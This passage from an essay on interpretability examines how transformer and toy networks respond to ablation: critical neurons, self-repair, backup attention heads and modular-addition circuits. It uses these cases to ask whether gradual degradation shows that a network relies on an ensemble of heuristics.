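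Again, how sudden the fall looks depends on the measure. Asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after losing one critical neuron, 46% after two and 0.0005% after three. Accuracy would have stayed perfect until the third neuron was lost.

The same study zeroed up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in each of three models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more. Perplexity, averaged over ten trials, rose gradually.

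Larger components can be critical too. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward layers contain many small networks called experts, only a few of which are active for each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of its 6,144 experts makes the model's output repetitive and uninformative.

### Why random damage misses the weak points

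If a model collapses only when it loses all four neurons in a critical group, a lesion that destroys each neuron with probability $p$ will cause collapse with probability $p^4$. For a 10% lesion, that is one chance in 10,000. Ten random trials therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such a group exists.

A single critical weight is easier to hit, but averaging can still hide the effect of losing it. A random lesion of 1% of Llama-7B's weights would include the super weight about once in a hundred tries. If losing the other weights did no harm, average accuracy over a hundred lesions would be 69.8% instead of 70.1%. The one lesion that included the super weight would raise average perplexity from 5.7 to 17.7 but leave the median unchanged.

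The same network can therefore degrade gradually under random damage and collapse under targeted damage. A Hopfield network near capacity, by contrast, collapses under almost any sufficiently large random cut. The collapse under targeted damage also does not show where a language model stores a particular ability, because losing the critical neurons made performance collapse on every benchmark together.

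### How later layers reduce the loss

Other ablations have surprisingly little effect because the rest of the network compensates for them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual sentences.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own term in the residual stream raises the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score falls when experimenters replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation) and let all the later layers recompute. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose a useful input.

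McGrath and colleagues therefore measured the later layers again after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 then raised the token's score much more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the compensation.

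Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the correct token's score by only 0.2. Self-repair makes up the other 0.3. An experimenter who measured only the drop would credit the head with less than half its normal contribution. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and ablating a head improved the prediction.

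Perhaps 30% of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before the model computes its final scores, a normalisation step divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by the smaller number $S'$ enlarges everything that is left. If the token's score was $L$ and the head's direct effect was $D$, and the replacement output contributes nothing, then

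$$\text{change in score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L-\frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

With $L=15$, $D=0.5$ and $S/S'=1.02$, the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change of scale would therefore account for all the repair in Rushing and Nanda's example. But it would hardly protect the model's answer, because it scales up rival tokens' scores too. If the runner-up had a score of 13, the correct token's lead would fall from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.5 without rescaling. Self-repair measured on one token's score can therefore overstate how much of the model's performance survives.

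Another part of the explanation may be that layers already cancel some of each other's output in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output, and cancels more when that output is stronger. If one layer adds 1 to a score and the next subtracts 0.3, ablating the first lowers the score by only 0.7. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern but does have backup heads, so cancellation can't explain every case.

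### Two heads that back each other up

Suppose head A normally adds 2 to the right answer's lead over its rival. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 1.8 when A's contribution is missing. The rest of the model subtracts 0.5 from that lead.

| Heads removed | Right answer's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – |
| A | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Removing the two heads one at a time suggests a total effect of 0.2, a tenth of the effect of removing both together. Accuracy stays at 100% when either head is removed alone but falls to zero when both are removed.

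In GPT-2 small, some attention heads compensate for the loss of others. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help write the name Mary to the output, and eight others serve as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the main three changes the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

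Gong and colleagues found backups by measuring how much each head's importance grew once the main three were removed. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not expose the backups. They also removed the main three while holding the heads they had identified at their normal outputs. The lead then fell sharply, which confirms that changes in those heads had been making up for the loss.

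Like the local code with spare copies described earlier, a model with many such pairs could degrade smoothly on average, even though each task that depended on a pair would fail all at once.

### Five induction heads and their community

Groups of linked heads can be much larger than a main set and its known backups. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the directions each component writes to in the residual stream with those that later components read from. A strong match means the earlier component can easily influence the later one. Using only these matches, Wang sorted most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

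Wang measured copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can't predict the tokens the first time, so its improvement on the repeat shows how well it copies. Wang then held selected attention heads at their average output.

| Heads ablated | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Their community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, matched by layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

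Random damage to a fifth of the heads barely affected copying, while targeted damage of the same size almost abolished it. Wang concluded that the other 25 heads, which do little individually, provide redundancy. They must do more than supply input to the five induction heads, because losing that input could do no further harm once the five were gone. But these figures don't show whether the 25 heads normally share the work of copying or take over only when the five are missing. Compensation in these experiments depends on particular heads, whereas equipotentiality would allow any intact heads to take over.

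### When joint ablation favours one answer

Joint ablation can also make a network that chooses between two procedures always use the same one. Khemais (2026) analysed this case in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Suppose a network must read plain questions literally but decode coded ones before reading them. It computes a score, then reads the question literally if the score is positive and decodes it if the score is negative. Two components each add 1.25 to the score for a plain question and subtract 1.25 for a coded one, while the rest of the network adds 0.5 in both cases.

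| Components deleted | Plain question | Coded question |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −2 |
| Either one | +1.75 | −0.75 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Deleting either component alone changes no decisions, but deleting both makes the network read everything literally and get every coded question wrong. Khemais proved that the scores for the two questions both become their original average, here 0.5, exactly when the deleted contributions cancel out across the questions and account for the whole difference between the scores.

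Whether a component seems decisive or dispensable can also depend on the method of ablation, even without self-repair. If an experimenter replaces one component's output on the coded question with its output on the plain one, the score rises from −2 to +0.5 and the decision changes. Zeroing the same component leaves the decision unchanged.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that looked up values in a list, using either a plain key or a coded version of it. Removing one direction from a single head's output made one network decode 93% of the plain keys by mistake, while it still answered 96% of the coded questions correctly. If both formats were equally common, overall accuracy would be about 50%, which could look like moderate damage even though the network had almost completely lost the ability to handle plain keys.

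Also removing part of the same layer's feed-forward output reversed the error. With this extra damage, the network again answered nearly all the plain questions correctly but now read 98% of the coded keys literally. In the idealised theory, any two ablations that meet the conditions must favour the same answer, so at least one of these did not meet them.

The conditions were rarely met. Across 39 ablations in five networks, a version that allowed some error applied to only 10% of question pairs, although both questions received the favoured reading in 44.5% of pairs. The theory treats components as independent, but ablating a head changes the input to later components. In the first 14 ablations, a cutoff based on the size of this interaction seemed to separate the cases the theory predicted well from those it predicted badly. When Khemais applied the cutoff to all 39, it failed for nine.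 Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83), but the experiments provide no reliable cutoff.

### Content rebuilt in later passes

Compensation in a looped transformer can come from the same layers when they run again. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. They estimated which directions in the residual stream correspond to particular concepts, then removed those directions while the model answered questions it had previously got right.

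| Removed from Ouro | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| One concept's direction, in the second pass only | 42 of 42 |
| One concept's direction, in passes two to four | 71% |
| Ten main directions, in the second pass only | 6 of 42 |

Removing ten random directions preserved 87 to 97% of correct answers in the models tested, so the third result was not simply due to the number of directions removed. The later passes could make up for a narrow deletion but not a broad one. An experimenter who removed only the single direction would have concluded that the second pass hardly mattered.

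Wang and Reid also tracked the recovery from pass to pass after replacing one concept with another during the second pass, for example to make the model reason about a different country. In the trials where the final answer didn't change, the answer implied by the new concept had a median rank of 7 among all tokens at the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth pass, its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place. The prompt was still available, so the later passes could work out the original concept again.

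Huginn, another looped model, runs a four-layer core a variable number of times, sixteen in this experiment, and feeds the encoded prompt back in before each pass. Removing ten directions near the end eliminated all 28 correct answers, while removing ten slightly earlier preserved 27. The result of the earlier removal is harder to interpret than Ouro's, because Wang and Reid's estimated directions are reliable in Huginn for only about two passes. But they also tested the prompt's role directly by no longer feeding it back in after the halfway point. The answer became unreadable within one pass, so the model had been continually recomputing it from the prompt.

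## Ablation in networks known to use heuristics or a single algorithm

Spare copies, self-repair and averaging can each smooth an ablation curve, whatever procedure the network has learned. Researchers who take a smooth curve as a sign of a heuristic ensemble therefore need an argument, and it usually goes like this:

1. Heuristic ensembles fail gradually under ablation.
2. Unified mechanisms fail abruptly.
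3. This network fails gradually.
4. So this network is probably a heuristic ensemble.

The second premise does most of the work. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{ensemble}\mid\text{gradual})}{P(\text{unified}\mid\text{gradual})}=\frac{P(\text{gradual}\mid\text{ensemble})}{P(\text{gradual}\mid\text{unified})}\times\frac{P(\text{ensemble})}{P(\text{unified})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of ensembles fail gradually, but so do 80% of unified mechanisms. The ratio is then 1.125, and someone who started at even odds and saw gradual failure should raise their probability of an ensemble only from 0.50 to 0.53. If just 10% of unified mechanisms failed gradually, that probability would rise to 0.90.

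With the first pair of figures, an abrupt failure would be more informative than a gradual one. An abrupt failure has a 10% chance in an ensemble and a 20% chance in a unified mechanism, so observing one would raise the probability of a unified mechanism from 0.50 to 0.67. Ten independent gradual curves would raise the probability of an ensemble from 0.50 to 0.76, but ten curves from one network aren't independent, because they all depend on the same spare parts.

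There is a good case for the inference. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for surviving damage, so there is no obvious reason for a learned algorithm to include backup components. Without backups, a ten-step chain works only 35% of the time after a 10% lesion. Researchers can also first find the components that a task depends on and then remove them. If accuracy still falls slowly, the lesions can't simply have missed the mechanism. That result would rule out a single chain of indispensable steps, which is probably what most people picture when they think of an algorithm.

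Networks whose mechanism researchers have worked out by other means provide some evidence of how often trained networks implement algorithms in that fragile way.

### Rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To see which components mattered, they replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output on a different prompt. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

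Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, to particular digits or to two identical numbers. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. A match required a 60% overlap between the prompts the neuron responded to most strongly and the prompts the rule covers.

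For each rule, the researchers set all its neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and for most rules it fell further on the prompts they cover than on the others. Many answers stayed correct because each prompt activates several rules. Some neurons also fail to activate on prompts they should cover, so removing them affected those prompts less.

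In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues chose the neurons separately for each prompt. They listed the rules that should apply to the prompt and zeroed the neurons that fitted those rules best. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those associated with rules that didn't apply, and this reduced accuracy much less. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

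The first premise therefore holds only for some kinds of damage. An ensemble combines the contributions of its components separately for each prompt, and a lesion that targets the components contributing to a given prompt can almost completely eliminate the ensemble's performance on it.

One weakness of this evidence is that the procedure matches many neurons to a rule partly because they raise the score of the right answer. Any network, even one that adds column by column, needs something near its output to favour 158 over 157, and removing it would harm only prompts with answers in that region. Nikankin and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that a linear classifier could not reliably read the answer from Llama3-8B's activations until about layer 16 of 32, where the neurons they studied begin. These neurons therefore do more than pass on an answer that earlier layers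 had already computed in an easily readable form.

The model's mistakes also seem to happen when its neurons together give the correct answer too little support. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but those neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

### Othello, Sudoku and chess

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of random games. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. Researchers found that a linear classifier could read the state of each square from the network's activations, and that editing those activations changed the network's predicted moves to match the edited board. Othello-GPT therefore became a standard example of a network with an internal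 model of its domain.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network computes the board and the legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of pieces make some move legal. The paper found 610 neurons that each detected, almost perfectly, a set of these arrangements that all permit the same move. In layers 3 to 6, ablating these neurons lowered the probability of that move by an average of 1.5 percentage points in games that contained one of the relevant arrangements. The probability of other squares changed by 0.03 points.

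The other squares serve as a control. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the 1.5 points lost by one square must be spread among about 60 others, an average gain of 0.025 points each, and the other squares changed by about that much. In the last layer, ablating such neurons instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15 points, so these neurons normally suppress it. The researchers suggested that this suppression helps the network spread its predictions evenly over all the legal moves, as its training on random games required.

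They thought a bag of independent heuristics was the best explanation but could not rule out that the network had also learned a single concise algorithm. One reply to the post questioned the distinction. An ordinary program for checking legal moves is a short loop, but when it runs, the processor performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine ran all the checks at once, they could look like a mass of unrelated rules. The reply suggested checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, in which case the list would be an algorithm. Another reply pointed out that the obvious way to reconstruct the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers.

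A network can apply one rule everywhere and still lose its abilities one at a time. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer that solves Sudoku. Some of its last-layer neurons each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. The researchers took 1,000 positions with two such cells and set the neurons for one of them to their average activation. The correct digit's score in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the other cell's score rose by 0.66. The rule is the same across the grid, but the damage was local because the network has separate neurons for separate cells.

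In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents its best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its choice of move only in certain positions. Looking ahead is a general procedure, the kind people usually contrast with heuristics. Yet damaging it would worsen the network's play in some positions but not others, just as damaging a narrow rule would.

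### Addition on a circle

The best-understood single algorithm in a transformer performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers, with 113 as the divisor. The model first memorised the training pairs and much later learned to answer nearly all the others correctly, a delay known as grokking.

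The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that peaks when $c$ matches the sum. It does this at five frequencies, which determine how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. If all five have equal weight, the score is

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

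The right answer scores 5, because every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer can come close to 1 at a few frequencies but not at all five. The formula makes it possible to work out what happens as frequencies disappear:

| Frequencies left | Right answer's lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 0.002 |

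The right answer scores highest every time, even with only one frequency. In a real network, small errors elsewhere would change the result first where the right answer's lead over the others was narrowest, so accuracy would decline as that lead shrank. This is a single algorithm, but its five frequencies run in parallel, and each can partly compensate for the loss of the others.

Nanda and colleagues found that ablating any one of the five frequencies significantly raised the network's prediction error, while removing all frequency components outside those five reduced it by 70%. The effect of ablation again depends on how performance is measured. If the scores in the formula are scaled to match the intact network's error of about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, removing frequency 52 raises the error to about 0.01, tens of thousands of times higher, but changes none of the answers.

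### Many neurons for each frequency

The five frequencies share 512 neurons, of which 433 respond almost entirely to one frequency each. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how these neurons jointly compute the scores. It treats the layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from its height at many points. Losing a few points makes such an estimate a little worse.

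He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, described the calculation as a majority vote. They trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron has one frequency, written below as $\omega=2\pi k/23$, and a phase $\phi$, which shifts its wave sideways. For inputs $x$ and $y$, its contribution to candidate $j$ is proportional to

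$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\underbrace{\cos\omega(x+y-j)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)}_{\text{noise}}\Big]$$

This assumes that the neurons square their input. Changing the trained network to do so left its accuracy perfect. Neurons with the same frequency carry the same signal, but their noise depends on their phase. Three such neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° cancel one another's noise exactly. If one is lost, the combined signal falls by a third and the noise no longer cancels exactly.

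With more neurons, each loss matters less. Suppose $N$ neurons with evenly spread phases share a frequency and a random lesion destroys a fraction $p$ of them. The signal falls to $(1-p)N$, and the noise that no longer cancels has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5\,p(1-p)N}$, so

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)N}{2.5\,p}}$$

The network has about 46 neurons for each of its 11 frequencies. Losing a tenth of the neurons leaves a ratio of 13, losing half leaves 4.3, and losing nine-tenths leaves 1.4. This algorithm should therefore degrade under random damage much as an ensemble of weak rules does.

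Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the algorithm determines the curve in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks to add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Under ordinary training, about 84 of these ended up nearly unused. When they changed the training to give every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the network spread the work almost evenly across the layer. In their checks, both versions used the same circular algorithm, and accuracy before damage was similar (99.8% and 97.6%).

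| Neurons deleted from the layer | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| At random: average accuracy from 0 to 80% deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Largest outgoing weights first: same average | 33% | 58% |
| Most harmful neuron first: number deleted before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first: share deleted with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |

The network that spreads the work across more neurons withstands damage better in the first three tests. It is more fragile in the fourth because the concentrated network can lose its idle neurons without performing worse. An ablation curve can therefore change greatly with the training method and the order of deletion, even when the algorithm is the same. An average of 67% also rules out a collapse under light random damage, but not a steep fall after more neurons are deleted.

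The second premise therefore fails for random damage to the networks that best fit the idea of a unified mechanism. These networks are tiny and were trained on one task, so we can't infer from them how often unified mechanisms in large language models fail gradually. But nobody deliberately built redundancy into them, and a figure of 80% no longer seems implausible.

### When an algorithm is made of rules

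Earlier researchers had described two different circuits for modular addition, the "clock" and the "pizza". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one scheme, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. In the networks, each frequency favours a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer belongs to every set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

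This is very close to how an ensemble finds 143 + 75 by combining a rule for answers ending in 8 with another for answers between 210 and 225. But in modular addition, one formula generates every neuron's rule, with only the frequency and phase changing, and no one has found such a formula for the mixture of ranges, remainders and digit patterns in Llama3-8B. If a short formula makes a mechanism unified, as the reply about Othello suggested, an ablation curve can't show whether a mechanism is unified, because removing one rule has the same effect whether or not a formula connects it to the rest.

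The choice of parts can also make an algorithm look more distributed than it is. Networks trained on modular multiplication, for example, multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The networks' computation involves only a few frequencies when the numbers are arranged by exponent. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the earlier belief that they use nearly every frequency to a method of analysis designed for addition. Removing the original frequencies one at a time would probably have produced a much more gradual decline than removing those found after rearranging the numbers.

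### Loss per input

Older tests of brains and connectionist networks measured more than average performance, and several of them also work on transformers. One records which inputs a lesion harms. Removing rules from a heuristic ensemble should harm performance on the inputs those rules served, while breaking a single chain should harm performance on nearly all inputs. Researchers have run this test on arithmetic, Othello and Sudoku, and found selective losses each time.

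Parallel algorithms can also produce selective losses. In the formula from He and colleagues, the factor $\cos^2(\omega(x-y)/2)$ depends on the difference between the inputs. At the lowest frequency, a pair that differs by 11 gets less than half a percent of the signal that a pair of equal numbers gets. Removing that frequency would therefore harm performance on some pairs more than others, and an experimenter might mistake the frequency component for a special rule for numbers that are close together.

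The test would be more useful if it predicted the losses in advance. If one formula predicts which inputs will fail after many different lesions, the network probably has a unified mechanism. An ensemble is more likely if each lesion needs its own explanation.

Researchers also have to follow each input through the whole series of lesions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed growing sets of components until the model's prediction changed. For 11 to 28% of predictions, removing a larger set restored the prediction that a smaller set had changed, and this happened in all four model designs checked. The median hid these reversals. An experimenter who tests only one size of lesion could therefore count an input as lost when slightly more damage would restore the original prediction.

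### Longer tasks made of similar parts

Lashley and Wiley lengthened their mazes by adding more turns of the same kind. A similar experiment could give a transformer the same lesion and test it on adding numbers with 4, 8 or 16 digits.

Suppose an ensemble has separate rules for each digit position, and a lesion breaks each position's rules independently with probability 0.1. The model will get a 4-digit sum right after 66% of lesions, but a 16-digit sum after only 19%. If a unified mechanism instead uses the same components for every digit, and a lesion disables them with probability 0.1, the model will get sums of either length right after 90% of lesions.

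But a lesion might only make the shared components unreliable, so that they get each digit wrong one time in ten. The averages would then be 66% and 19% again. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter would have to give one damaged model many sums. Broken rules for particular positions would cause errors at those positions every time, while an unreliable shared component would cause errors at different positions from one sum to the next.

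No one appears to have run this test on a transformer. In the closest study, deleting layers harmed long reasoning much more than short answers, but the long problems were also of a different kind. The models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would be poor subjects because they read a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues noted that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

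### Removing a cue and a component together

When Lashley destroyed the visual cortex of rats that were already blind, they lost the maze habit, so that area must have done more than process sight. The equivalent test in a transformer is to remove a cue from the input and then ablate the component that seems to use it. The ablation should do no further harm if the component belongs to a heuristic based on that cue alone, but should reduce performance further if it belongs to a mechanism that also uses other cues.

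Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran a closely related test on Laya, a transformer that reads a text and picks one of several options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing when to choose it. The researchers moved each name to a different option's description and tested a version of Laya that they had trained further. On 66.9% of questions, it picked the option with the right name and the wrong description.

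They then blocked attention from each option's marker, the position where the model reads that option's score, to the option's name in four of the 28 layers. After this, the model followed the misplaced name on only 16.2% of questions. With the names in their proper places, the same ablation lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%. An ordinary ablation test would have suggested that these connections were useless, because the model could use the descriptions instead.

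Other versions of the model, trained on examples with scrambled names, seldom followed a misplaced name. But when Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions, these versions followed the misplaced names on 56 to 58% of questions. Training had left the name rule in place, but a rule based on the descriptions normally overrode it. Making the two cues disagree gave good evidence of an ensemble, which an ablation curve on ordinary inputs could not have provided.

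The name rule was spread across many attention heads. Ablating any single head changed how often the model followed names by at most 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. So even one narrow heuristic can degrade gradually as heads are removed.

An experiment that followed Lashley's design would add one step, replacing the names with neutral letters before blocking the same connections. The replacement alone left accuracy at 85.3%, compared with 86.4%. Any further loss after blocking would show that those connections carry something besides the name.

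### Equal-sized ablations at different sites

Lashley compared lesions of similar size in different areas to test whether location mattered. Researchers now routinely make the same comparison in transformers, where location clearly matters. Qin and colleagues disabled models by zeroing a few critical neurons, but could not disable them by zeroing attention neurons, even the highest-ranked ones.

Sites can also specialise by subject. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating neurons important to tasks in a domain harmed performance in that domain more than ablating neurons important to tasks outside it. This held for every domain, whether the neurons were set to zero, to their average, or to their values on a different input. The result shows that different domains rely on different neurons, but each domain could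 have either a unified mechanism or its own bag of heuristics.

Ablations bear on that question only if the sites lie within the mechanism for one task. Even then, ablating different parts of a single algorithm can give unequal results. The network that adds modulo 113 has 44 neurons for frequency 14. If the five frequencies have equal weight, deleting all 44 reduces the right answer's lead from 2.41 to 1.46. Deleting 44 neurons spread evenly over the five frequencies weakens each frequency by about a tenth and reduces the lead only to about 2.17, ignoring any noise that no longer cancels.

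A better design uses two candidate sets and more than one measure. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ranked attention heads by their sensitivity to the content of a reasoning problem and, separately, to its abstract form. The researchers zeroed equal numbers of heads from each ranking, up to half the heads in the model. For comparison, they zeroed the same number from a random group that excluded both sets. They measured accuracy and how closely the model's answers matched people's. If one set carries content-based shortcuts and the other an abstract procedure, the two ablations should change the kind of answer as well as the number of errors.

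Random controls become less useful as lesions grow. In GPT-2-large, the group of linked heads that Wang identified contained 184 of the 720 heads. Ablating random sets of that size removed 20 to 24% of the model's ability to copy. Ablating the group removed all of it, but also multiplied perplexity on ordinary text by about 120. A lesion that disrupts nearly everything is weak evidence of where copying takes place. Small lesions are still subject to self-repair, since Gong and colleagues found that backup heads increasingly compensate as the main heads weaken.

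### Recovery of items left out of retraining

When Hinton and Sejnowski retrained their damaged network on some words, it also improved on words they had left out. The same experiment could be run on a transformer by damaging its arithmetic, retraining it on some sums and testing it on others. A single mechanism used for every sum should recover on all of them, while an ensemble of heuristics should recover only on sums that use the heuristics restored by retraining.

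The choice of sums to omit from retraining is critical, because heuristics also apply to many inputs. If the damage removed a rule for answers between 150 and 180, retraining on 226 − 68 could restore the rule for every answer in that range, so the experimenter would have to omit the whole range. Recovery there would then suggest that the damage affected something shared across ranges, though this could again be an output pathway.

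A damaged network's recovery should also be compared with a new network's learning. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned from 30% of the possible pairs and went on to answer the rest, so retraining a damaged network on a few pairs could teach it the others from scratch. Recovery would show that something had survived the damage only if it were faster than a new network's learning.

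No one appears to have run this test on a transformer either. Several studies have retrained language models after removing layers, but without omitting the inputs that a particular rule handles. Sager and colleagues retrained their undamaged addition networks to subtract. The concentrated network took 640 passes through the data, the distributed network 1,540, and a new network 1,410. When they first deleted the concentrated network's nearly unused neurons, retraining took almost twice as long. Fast retraining can therefore depend on nearly unused neurons as well as on knowledge that the old and new tasks share, and a recovery experiment would have to control for both.
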